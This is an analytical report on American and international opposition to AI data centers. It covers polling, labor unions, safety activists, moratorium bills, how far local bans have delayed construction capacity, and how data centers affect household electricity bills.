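Annenberg's survey is the best evidence that opposition to data centers is separate from pessimism about AI. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to be meaningful. Frequent AI users were less likely to be pessimistic about AI than people who never used it (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% against 64%).

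In ITIF's poll, by contrast, Americans favored building more data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 18 points, but opposed building more to train AI models by 2 points, a 20-point drop in net support. When asked about a new data center in their own community, with no purpose given, they opposed it by 20 points. The questions differ in other ways, but the results suggest that location matters about as much as AI does.

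Seb Wride of Public First concluded that the rise in opposition reflected growing concern about AI in general. But a single survey can't show that concern grew, and Annenberg, which asked twice, found no increase. Both results make sense if people's views of AI stayed the same but more people came to see data centers as part of AI.

Two experiments on how people judge data centers also produced different results. In November 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans for Harvard's Salata Institute found that people judged data centers much as they did car factories or warehouses. A later University of Virginia experiment, summarized in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), found that people judged landfills and nuclear plants on their merits but judged data centers by their opinion of the AI industry. Opinion may have changed between the two studies, but they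 also compared data centers with different facilities.

*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) examines what people say about data centers outside of polls, using 798 Reddit posts and their 102,328 comments from more than a decade up to January 2026. A language model classified 31% of the posts as against data centers, 12% as in favor and 57% as taking no position. Among the posts against, 43% were mainly about water and electricity, 34% about secrecy and contested approvals, 13% about political efforts to stop construction, and 8% about who pays and who benefits.

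That result comes partly from the method, because the researchers told the model to count as opposition any worry about water, power, cost or health, and any news that a project had been rejected. The share in favor is also uncertain, because the researchers found only 12 of those 96 posts clear enough to sort by theme. None of the four clusters was about job loss or dangerous AI, but a search for "data center" would miss people who discuss those fears without mentioning data centers. The study does show that secrecy is a major complaint in its own right, which most polls don't cover.

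### Who gains from construction

Construction unions have good reason to support data centers. In Columbus, Ohio, data centers make up 60% of the work of one local branch of the electrical workers' union, the IBEW, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). The IBEW opposes moratoriums and asks for labor standards instead, the policy tracker MultiState reports. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), which represents more than 3 million workers, signed an agreement with OpenAI. In April, NABTU (2026) announced its first contract under that agreement. The contract covers OpenAI's Stargate site in Michigan, the project that Saline Township's board had tried to reject.

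Other unions see AI as a threat to their members. In April, about six union leaders stood with Senator Bernie Sanders when he called for a national moratorium, although their unions belong to the AFL-CIO, as the building trades do (*Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, Bloomberg Law). In September, AI companies and unions formed a joint group to work with governments on data center standards (*AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, Nichols, 2026). Two months later, the organizer Stephen Lerner called on unions to join the opposition (*It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers*, Portside, 2026).

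Construction unions and opponents of data centers may be more useful to each other than they seem. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public hostility puts construction unions in a strong position to make demands. A company that fears losing a council vote needs union members at the hearing more, and should be willing to offer the unions more in return. But the data center still gets built under such a deal, so it helps only those opponents who want better terms.

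Landowners can also gain a great deal from a sale, while their neighbors have to live with what gets built. In Saline, the landowners joined the developer's lawsuit against the township.

Local councils often want the tax revenue from data centers, even when state officials have turned against the projects. In November 2026 Arizona's attorney general asked Cochise County to postpone any decision on a planned SpaceX data center. The county board dismissed the request in a letter, saying it had no legal basis, Heatmap reports. One reason for such disputes is that a county can collect property tax from a data center while the state gives up sales tax on its equipment. Georgia estimated that its tax breaks for data centers cost $2.5 billion in a single year, according to figures NationofChange cites.

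Approving a project can be risky for a council too. Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, threw out the whole town council in 2024 after it approved an Amazon data center, according to *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026).

### The groups that fear advanced AI

In February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together through London. PauseAI wants to halt the development of frontier AI, and Pull the Plug, a new British group, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. The march drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The marchers included illustrators angry that AI companies had used their work, and people worried about human extinction. Many mentioned data centers and water. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests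 against British data centers the same weekend, supported the march.

This was tiny compared with the American campaign against data centers, which held 142 protests in 42 states on July 18. Local fights over data centers offer safety campaigners a much larger audience. But a campaign over water bills may win a water-saving cooling system and then dissolve without affecting AI development. Even if a campaign blocks a data center, the company can train the same model elsewhere.

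People who want AI to be safer do not all want fewer data centers. When Tran wrote in April, Anthropic was the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, which funds candidates who favor safety rules, but Anthropic also needs enormous computing sites. Tran adds that political groups on both sides of the AI debate have mostly ignored the local effects that anger residents.

Some of the industry's critics are wary of the safety campaigners in turn. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that warnings of catastrophe serve as advertising for AI companies because they make the products seem powerful. The warnings could still be correct, even if companies benefit from them. Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that "AI" is too vague a target for useful policy, which is a problem for anyone drafting a law. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Pull the Plug, told Transformer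 that campaigners need not choose between present harms and future ones. People can march against both, but a bill in Congress has to specify what it restricts.

### What Congress could offer each group

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in early 2026 to pause construction of new AI data centers nationwide. In a Heatmap Pro poll of 4,118 registered voters from May 15 to 28, Democrats backed a national moratorium by 66% to 19%, independents by 58% to 21% and Republicans by 55% to 28%.

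In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more direct restriction on AI, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A company could comply with the data center bill by training larger models at sites it already has, but the superintelligence bill would restrict the models themselves. Neither bill has become law.

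A more modest bill could divide the coalition. In August, Representative Josh Riley of New York proposed making data center companies pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. Many voters who tell pollsters they want a halt might settle for that, leaving fewer people demanding a moratorium or a ban.

### What the industry has offered and spent

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts), started with $140 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Brookings reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, each gave $50 million of that. The super PAC's affiliate, Build American AI, spent at least $2.54 million on television advertising, with a particular focus on Ohio, according to the news site DeSmog.

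Ruddock thinks the industry got little for this money in November 2026. Georgia and Maine elected governors who had called for pauses on data centers, and Ohio voters approved a series of restrictions. Ruddock opposes the data center boom, but cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. Democrats did well across the country, and some of the industry's candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

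The companies can easily afford to try again, since $140 million is less than two hours of the five biggest spenders' planned investment.

Local benefit agreements, in which a developer promises a community money, jobs or limits on nuisance, may work better than advertising. The payments for fire departments and farmland in Saline are an example. The Rainey Center, an advocacy group, tested arguments for data centers and found that those about taxes and jobs were more persuasive than those about national security and China. But local benefits may not be enough. In ITIF's poll about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% of respondents preferred to leave it empty and 33% chose a data center.

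### Attacks on property and people

A few opponents of AI have turned to violence. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam and vandalized Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers." Days later, an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither April attack injured anyone.

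Research on other movements suggests that violence usually reduces public support. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that white voters in counties near nonviolent Black-led protests in the 1960s became somewhat more likely to vote Democratic. It also found that violent protests pushed white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, possibly by enough to decide the presidential election. But Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that local support for spending on public schools rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot.

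A movement's moderates can benefit from its radicals. In experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, people who read about a radical faction's tactics became more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement. The effect occurred because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison, so it depends on whether the public can tell the two factions apart. That may be hard with opponents of data centers, many of whom belong to new local groups with no well-known leaders to speak for them.

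## Has opposition slowed the AI buildout as a whole?

By late 2026, opponents had delayed only a small share of the American computing capacity due to open in 2027. They could have more effect on the capacity due in 2028, because builders haven't started most of it and much of it needs permits from states that have become stricter.

### How much capacity is late

The lowest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers through local filings and satellite images. Its analysts reviewed each project in places with moratoriums. In October 2026 they found about 21 GW of planned capacity there, but thought only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). That is 11% of the planned capacity in those places, and equal to 6% of the 38 GW the firm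 expected to open in 2027.

Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) explain in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that the number is so low because most of the projects either already had legal protection or would not need the blocked approval until after the pause ended.

The 2.3 GW leaves out the pause on environmental permits in Texas. According to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026), New York's order has delayed nearly 1 GW. If the 2.3 GW includes none of New York's delayed capacity, the total rises to about 3.3 GW, or 9% of the 2027 figure.

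SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies, and outsiders can't check most of the data behind them. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that companies would build only about 25 GW in 2027, when the firm was forecasting 43 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, answered that 40 campuses at an advanced stage of construction would alone deliver more than 24 GW that year. They now expect over 50 GW worldwide. Davis and Olson also conclude that construction is still surging, but they rely on SemiAnalysis, so their estimate isn't independent. They also present the firm's worldwide forecast as a forecast for the United States.

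Much higher estimates of late capacity are in circulation, but they cover every cause of delay.

| Source | Estimate | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | 2.3 GW likely to be late | Local moratoriums |
| SemiAnalysis, in Davis and Olson | Nearly 1 GW delayed | New York's order |
| Sightline Climate | 30–50% of capacity due in 2026 may be late | All |
| Goldman Sachs | Perhaps only half of planned capacity gets built in the near term | All |
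| Morgan Stanley | 38 GW too little power for data centers in 2026–2028 | Power supply |

The Sightline figure is from Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026), and Goldman's is from The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026). Morgan Stanley's 38 GW matches the capacity due in 2027 only by coincidence.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) criticize the Sightline estimate in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Sightline expected about 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 but counted only 5 GW under construction. By SemiAnalysis's count, the two largest builders alone had more than 5 GW under way. Many of the missing projects were announcements by newcomers without financing or equipment, and nobody with experience expected them to open in 2026. The criticism is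 convincing for the 2026 total, though it comes from a competitor of Sightline.

Morgan Stanley expects the federal government to keep supporting construction but sees the accumulation of local decisions as the real constraint, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*. SemiAnalysis could still be right about the totals, because towns can decide where a company builds and how much it pays without reducing how much it builds.

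It is also too early for the totals to show much effect from opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening. Local governments adopted most of their restrictions in 2026, and a project that a developer gave up that year might otherwise have opened in 2029 or 2030. *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028 despite bans* (Morales, 2026) likewise reports that the effects are likely to take years to appear. In the same projection, capacity almost triples if sites at risk of delay are included.

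### What could change in 2028

Barkin and colleagues report that construction has begun on about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW of data centres due in 2027 in the 20 states with the most capacity. They expect another 62.2 GW nationwide in 2028, most of it not yet started. Goldman Sachs puts the 2028 addition at 52 GW, according to *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (Business Standard, 2026).

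Just before the November election, Barkin and colleagues estimated how much of the 2028 capacity was in states where the next governor might pause construction. The estimate was about 30 GW if the candidate proposing a pause won every such race, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidate always won. Texas has about 18 GW, close to 30% of the national total, and its voters elected the candidate who wanted a pause, Gina Hinojosa. After the election, she repeated that Texas should stop issuing new data center permits until it has laws to protect residents, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026).

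The Texas legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027, so a new pause could last about five months. If it delayed every Texas project due in 2028 by that long, and projects opened at an even pace through the year, about 7.5 GW would slip into 2029, or 12% of the national addition. The real number would probably be lower, because some projects already have permits and others have time to spare. Even so, a single governor could cause a longer delay than the 300-plus local moratoriums have.

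Most other winning candidates' demands would slow the buildout less. Barkin and colleagues worry little about conditions such as water studies or payments for grid upgrades, because a developer can meet them and still build.

### Why projects are late

Oracle planned to open Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico, in late 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it to get its first power in 2029. Both opponents and the developers' own plans contributed to the delay.

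The campus needed two gas plants. The developers asked for limits just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply, but state officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the state postponed its decision by three months and ordered a hearing. Oracle withdrew the plans in April and proposed fuel cells instead, which would still need gas.

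The gas would have to come through a new pipeline. New Mexico's land office refused to let it cross state land, and federal staff objected that the builder lacked a required approval from the state's historic preservation office. A full federal review followed in May. Oracle later sent a force majeure notice, which companies normally use to avoid liability for events outside their control. Opponents slowed several of these steps, but the project needed the unbuilt pipeline within months and might have been late even if nobody had objected.

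Other projects were late without any dispute with the neighbors. The developer of a data center for Nebius in New Jersey promised the first 50 MW within four months, but the work took ten or eleven, which is still fast for the industry. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and the cooling system took longer to install than the building took to put up.

Inexperience probably makes such delays more common. First-time developers are building almost half of the American data center pipeline, according to a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week. Builders are also short of workers and gas turbines. Mills (2026) reports in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that Goldman considers the grid the biggest bottleneck.

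Financial problems may soon explain more of the delay than they have so far. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, and President Trump blamed the Democrats' election victory. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, reply that the shares were already falling in October. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If construction slows in 2027, weak revenue will be at least as good an explanation as protest. The two causes can also reinforce each other. Morgan Stanley now advises investors to treat local backlash as a project cost, and lenders who expect local opposition may charge more interest.

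The supply of chips is a separate limit on the buildout. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described shortages of memory and advanced chips, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think these could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. In that case, blocking a data center might not reduce computing at all. Suppose companies have sites ready for 38 GW but only enough chips to fill 35 GW. If opponents delay 2.3 GW of sites, the remaining 35.7 GW is still enough for all the chips. If there were enough chips for 40 GW, the same delay would reduce computing by the full 2.3 GW.

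### How much time the lost capacity costs

Percentages of capacity are hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the total is growing. Suppose capacity starts at C and grows by a factor g each year, so that after t years it is C × gᵗ. If opposition removes a share s of it, capacity is only (1 − s) × C × gᵗ. To reach the level it would otherwise have had, it must keep growing for d more years, where (1 − s) × gᵈ = 1. Solving for d gives the delay in years:

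d = −ln(1 − s) / ln(g)

Goldman estimates that American data center capacity has grown by nearly 30% in 2026, according to Cailian Press. The table compares that rate with a doubling every year.

| Share of all capacity lost | Delay if capacity grows 30% a year | Delay if capacity doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.8 months | 1.1 months |
| 10% | 4.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 30% | 16.3 months | 6.2 months |

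The faster an industry grows, the less time it loses from a given percentage cut. This is one reason opponents of AI have a harder task than opponents of nuclear power did once growth in electricity demand slowed.

The formula assumes a steady growth rate and the permanent loss of the same share every year. The 6% from SemiAnalysis compares late projects with a single year's additions, so it is neither a permanent loss nor a share of all capacity. At 30% growth, a year's additions make up 23% of the total at the end of the year, so losing 6% of them lowers the total by 1.4%, a delay of less than three weeks. To cause a six-month delay, opponents would have to remove about 12% of all American capacity, or more than half of one year's additions.

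Lost capacity could cause a longer delay if it also slowed later growth, for example by deterring investors. The delay could be shorter if chips were the real limit. The formula measures electrical capacity, not the abilities of AI models, which improve with better chips and software even at existing sites.

### Ways around a refusal

The simplest way around a refusal is to build in another county, and 86% of American counties still had no restriction in October 2026. Many of those lack enough power or fiber-optic cable, but Davis and Olson map 539 planned sites and another 181 under construction. In San Marcos, Texas, the city council voted 5 to 2 against rezoning land for a $1.5 billion campus, and Data Center Frontier suggests the developer may look elsewhere. Published counts of cancelled projects don't include how much of that capacity companies later built at other sites, so the amount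 is unknown.

Moving a data center project to another site costs less if the replacement goes up quickly. Meta has put servers in tent-like structures that it aims to finish in six months, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). Companies also have strong reasons to find another site. By October 2026, they had signed nearly $1 trillion of noncancelable data center leases that year, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report.

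A company can also build within the rules. Some projects have been exempt because they were already pending, as in Birmingham, and others can stay below a size limit. New York's order applies above 50 MW, a proposal in Delaware above 100 MW and one in Maine above 20 MW. Morgan Stanley sees a case for keeping projects below such limits. Doing so suits a company that can spread its servers over many buildings, but is less useful for one that wants a single gigawatt campus.

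A state can also overrule its counties. Michigan did so in 2023 for large wind and solar farms, whose developers can now apply to a state commission if a local government turns them down. But in 2026 several states added restrictions of their own, including Oregon, which stopped issuing air and water permits for data centers until July 2027. A developer who persuades a state to take over the decision may find the state harder to satisfy than the county.

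Congress has overridden local objections to other infrastructure. A 1996 law limits the grounds on which towns can refuse mobile phone towers, and a 2005 law gave a federal regulator the final say on where companies put gas import terminals. Congress could pass a similar law for data centers, but the November ballot results would make voting for it risky for members of either party.

Developers can avoid local zoning without a new law by building on federal land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. But a campus there may still need state environmental permits, and its power lines and pipelines may have to cross other people's land. Project Jupiter had trouble partly because of the land its pipeline had to cross.

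### Pauses in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands

Governments were pausing data center construction before the AI boom, when a typical site needed 10 to 25 MW, according to the Gartner analyst Autumn Stanish in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Three of these pauses are old enough to show where demand for data centers went.

| Country | What the government or grid operator did | What happened next |
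|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to early 2022 | Developers built in Johor, across the border in Malaysia |
| Ireland | Refused new grid connections around Dublin from about 2022 | Data centers with existing contracts kept growing |
| Netherlands | Paused most hyperscale projects in 2022, then restricted them for good | Construction continued in two exempt areas |

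Singapore is the clearest case of displacement. Its government stopped approving new data centers for a time to save land and electricity, and when it resumed, it chose four projects totaling only about 80 MW. Nearby Johor, which has cheaper land and is close enough to serve customers in Singapore, went from roughly 10 MW of data centers in 2021 to several hundred within four years. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because AI increased demand everywhere, but probably less of it would have been in Johor.

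Data centers also met opposition across the border. By late 2024 a Johor state committee had rejected nearly 30% of the applications it received, mainly over water and power. *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (Khanna, 2026) reports resistance from residents in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. A company that moves to escape one refusal can therefore meet another a few years later, although it will have opened some sites in the meantime.

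In Ireland, data centers kept growing more through exemptions from the halt around Dublin than by moving elsewhere. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024 because companies kept filling sites that already had connections. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centers connect if they provide enough generation or storage of their own.

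The Dutch pause owed the most to protest. Residents and farmers had fought a 200 MW campus Meta planned in Zeewolde, and Meta abandoned it in July 2022. Meta had announced a campus at Talavera de la Reina in Spain four months earlier, but there is no proof that it replaced the Dutch one. The Dutch government exempted two northern areas that already had hyperscale sites, so the pause also moved construction within the country.

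There is no good evidence in any of the three cases that companies built less worldwide. But a company in 2022 could easily find room for 80 MW across a border, while a gigawatt is harder to place. Khanna reports protests in 15 European countries in November 2026 and resistance in Chile, India and the suburbs of Tokyo. Moving projects elsewhere should become more expensive as more places refuse them.

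### Frontier training or everyday use

AI companies use data centers both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. Training can take place far from any city, so a company needs only a few communities to agree to host a site. Developers of frontier models have used giant campuses in Abilene, Texas, and in Indiana and Georgia, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. This weakens the argument, presented in the debate-brief newsletter Debate Arguments, that a construction moratorium slows frontier AI because training needs hyperscale sites.

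Data centers far from cities can handle much everyday AI use. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a user 4,000 kilometers from a data center waits an extra 0.04 seconds for a round trip. Users are unlikely to notice that delay with a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. It matters more for live conversation or for controlling machines, which need computing nearby.

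The largest sites attract the most resistance. Morgan Stanley warns that opposition grows faster than the size of the site, and a frontier developer can't easily split one training campus among several towns. The delay to Project Jupiter, which is meant to serve OpenAI, may therefore matter more for frontier AI than dozens of pauses in counties with no large project.

If data center capacity does fall short, ordinary users might notice before frontier AI slows, because each company decides what to cut. Training still used most of AI's electricity in January 2026, according to TBPN Digest. Suppose a company has 1,000 MW, uses 600 MW of it for training and loses 60 MW. It can leave training untouched and cut everyday use by 15%, through higher prices or tighter limits on customers, or it can protect customers and cut training by 10%. A company racing to build the best model has reason to protect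 training, but it needs customers' money to pay for the next one. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in February 2026 and would have grown faster with more computing power, Chiam and colleagues write, so cutting everyday use is expensive too.

### Who gains when sites are scarce

Restrictions can help the companies that already have capacity. A moratorium usually doesn't affect existing data centers, but it makes new ones harder for competitors to build. If customers reduce their use by 1% for every 2% increase in price, a 6% shortfall in the supply of computing raises the price by about 12%. A company whose sites are all open then earns about 12% more without building anything.

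Morgan Stanley thinks that Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent out space in data centers, are in a relatively good position. Their sites average roughly 5 to 10 MW, below most size limits, and they have dealt with local communities for longer. The newcomers who make up almost half of the pipeline have no finished sites to rely on. Strict conditions also favor rich companies, which can most easily pay for a new substation or a different cooling system.

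The biggest AI companies don't necessarily want restrictions, because they have the largest expansion plans and so the most to lose from a long statewide freeze. The gains from restrictions go to whoever owns finished or permitted capacity, which includes small landlords as well as large companies. MacCarthy and Klaus add that slower construction could help AI developers by pushing them towards useful products and away from spending that revenue may never cover.

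### Whether delay helps other countries

Lichtenberg writes that China's government can build data centers where and when it wants with little local resistance, while American developers increasingly can't. If the United States slows down and China does not, China catches up by the length of the delay. On the evidence so far, local moratoriums have caused a delay of a few weeks. A long freeze in Texas and several other states could extend it to months, which would matter more in a close race.

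The argument is weaker if China's main problem is a shortage of chips. American export controls limit its access to the most advanced chips, and delaying a campus in Ohio doesn't give a Chinese company any more of them. The chips meant for that campus would more likely go to another American site or to an allied country.

American companies could also build data centers abroad, where they would still control the computing but another government would have jurisdiction over it. Cailian Press reported that Trump has said he would try hard to stop this and has threatened enormous taxes on companies that do it. If the threat works, companies will have one less alternative when an American community refuses a project, and American opponents will have more influence over how much is built in total.

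## Could opponents slow AI through its electricity supply?

A decision about one transmission line, gas plant or electricity rate can affect many data centers. A developer who loses a vote in one county can try the next, but both sites may depend on the same power line. Governor Abbott's audit of new grid connections in Texas covered up to 300 projects, far more than any county could have stopped. Decisions about power also concern more people than a rezoning does, because everybody pays a power bill, including people who would never attend a hearing about a building 50 miles away.

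Delays in getting power hurt AI companies much more than high prices do. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus costs $40 billion to build and fill with chips, and lasts five years on average, so it costs $8 billion a year. If it ran nonstop and paid 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $526 million a year. Doubling the price of power would raise its total costs by only 6%. But if the chips are ready and have to wait for power, each month of delay wastes about $670 million, more than a full year's electricity bill.

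### Who decides

| Body | What it decides | Who chooses its members |
|---|---|---|
| State utility commission | Electricity rates and, in most states, new power lines | Voters in about ten states, usually governors elsewhere |
| Regional grid operator | Which new lines a region needs, and how its wholesale market runs | Mostly its member companies |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Wholesale market rules, and who pays for lines between states | The president, with the Senate's consent |
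| Air regulator, usually a state agency | Pollution permits for gas plants and on-site turbines | Usually the governor |

The largest grid operator, PJM, serves about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois, including northern Virginia's data centers.

A utility commission can set tough terms for a data center more easily than it can deny it power. A regulated utility normally has a legal duty to serve customers in its territory, and the commission must let the utility earn a fair return on money it spends prudently.

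### How a grid upgrade reaches a household bill

Suppose a utility's grid costs $400 million a year, and the utility divides that cost among customer groups by their share of demand at the busiest hour, roughly as ordinary rates do. Its 500,000 households account for half of a 4,000 MW peak, so each pays $400 a year. If a data center then adds 1,000 MW to the peak, the households' share falls to 40%, but they also pay 40% of the cost of any new lines and substations.

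| What happens | Grid cost per year | Each household pays | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $400 million | $400 | – |
| Upgrade costs $60 million a year, ordinary rates | $460 million | $368 | −$32 |
| Upgrade costs $150 million a year, ordinary rates | $550 million | $440 | +$40 |
| $150 million upgrade, then the data center closes | $550 million | $550 | +$150 |
| $150 million upgrade, and the data center pays for all of it | $550 million | $320 | −$80 |

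In this example, the data center lowers household bills if its upgrade costs less than $100 million a year and raises them if it costs more. This is one reason honest researchers studying different places can reach different conclusions.

A large-load tariff, which sets special rates and contract terms for very big users, is meant to achieve the result in the last row. It also protects households if the data center closes early, usually by making the company pay for most of the power it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. In July 2025, Ohio's commission required new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of their reserved power for up to 12 years. Connection requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the lost projects were probably speculative, so the drop is weak evidence of how much construction will fall.

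### Have data centers raised bills?

The strongest evidence that data centers have not raised residential electricity rates comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). The paper estimates that every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered those rates by about 0.4%. By this estimate, data centers reduced the average household's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. The reason, as in the example above, is that a new customer helps pay for wires and power plants that already exist.

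Developers may choose states where power is getting cheaper anyway, which would make data centers' effect on prices look better than it is. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues compared states by the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave them. They argue that, after accounting for population and economic output, the plan is connected to today's electricity prices only through data centers. But the plan predicts data center growth only weakly, and states with a lot of highway may also have cheap wind or gas.

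The 6% also looks too large. Data centers' share of American electricity use more than doubled over those five years, to about 4.5%, so they added perhaps 2% or 3% to the total. Even if serving them had cost nothing, spreading existing costs over that much more electricity would have lowered the average price by no more than about 3%. Watten and colleagues also credit cheaper new power plants, which might explain some of the remaining drop. Watten and Blanford work for a research institute that electric utilities largely fund.

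Other findings point in the same direction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing demand has tended to lower retail prices at the state level, and that inflation-adjusted prices fell in North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska while those states added a lot of demand. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consulting firm E3, identifies PJM as the main exception. It also cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in retail rates across some counties after their first data center arrived.

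PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and the price it pays rose to a record for 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the increase to data centers. Tran divides this among the region's households and gets $25 to $35 a month each. But businesses buy power too, and homes use only a little over a third of American electricity. If households paid in proportion to their use, each would pay about $11 a month. Some analysts also object that the price depended on PJM's demand forecasts, which have been wrong before.

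Congestion, meaning the extra cost of power where lines are full, is a smaller effect. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* reports a University of Southern California finding that a location's first data center raised this cost by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in its first year. If a utility passed on the full increase, a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $2.30 more each month.

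The past may be a poor guide because Rhodium Group notes that American electricity sales were flat from 2010 to 2020, and utilities had little need to build. The latest federal forecast puts sales in 2027 about 10% above their 2023 level, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse their result.

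Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the effect of opening all 371 data centers announced in Texas, a total of 38.9 GW, by 2030. Household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the summer season, or $16.40 more per 1,000 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour depending on the year's weather. Companies will probably not build everything they have announced, but even with only a quarter of the data centers, the wholesale part of the increase would be 60% as large.

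About two-thirds of the increase ($11.24 of the $16.40) comes from higher wholesale prices, and $5.20 comes from new transmission. A large-load tariff that made data centers pay for every new line would therefore leave most of the increase in place.

### Georgia's commission changes hands

Georgia's Republican-controlled Public Service Commission approved six rate increases in three years, which added $43 a month to the average household's bill, according to *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026). In November 2025, Democrats Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson beat two of the commission's Republican incumbents by more than 25 points each.

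The following month, before the winners took their seats, the old commission approved Georgia Power's plan to add almost 10 GW of supply, mostly from gas and mainly for data centers. Democrats held only two of the five seats throughout 2026, so they could question the company but not outvote its supporters. Meanwhile, Georgia Power froze its basic rates and lowered bills over the summer.

That did not save the Republican majority in November 2026. Hubbard won again, and Shelia Edwards won an open seat against a Republican whom industry groups had backed with more than $3 million. The 2025 result is better evidence of anger over bills, because those were the only statewide races that year, whereas in 2026 Democrats also won other statewide offices.

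The new majority takes over in January 2027 and has not yet made any decisions. Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026) reports that Hubbard wants to start with hearings on why bills are high. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas* reports that the Democrats are targeting the company's gas plants. They may find it hard to cancel plants that the old commission approved and Georgia Power has begun to pay for.

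A planned OpenAI data center in Savannah will be an early test. It would need 3.2 GW, more than the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis expected local moratoriums to delay nationwide. Georgia Power said the deal would take $15 a month off a typical bill, according to the Newsweek article *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026). Fortune describes the $15 as "downward pressure," which means bills could still rise, but by less than they would without the deal. Outsiders can't check either version because the public copy of the contract is heavily redacted.

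### Power lines in Maryland and West Virginia

The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a 67-mile power line that the New Jersey company PSEG wants to build across farmland north and west of Baltimore. PJM chose it in 2023, largely to serve growing demand from data centers, many of them in Virginia. Landowners on the route would have towers nearby but wouldn't get the tax revenue from those data centers. Many refused to let surveyors onto their land, and in 2025 a federal judge ordered dozens of them to allow the surveys.

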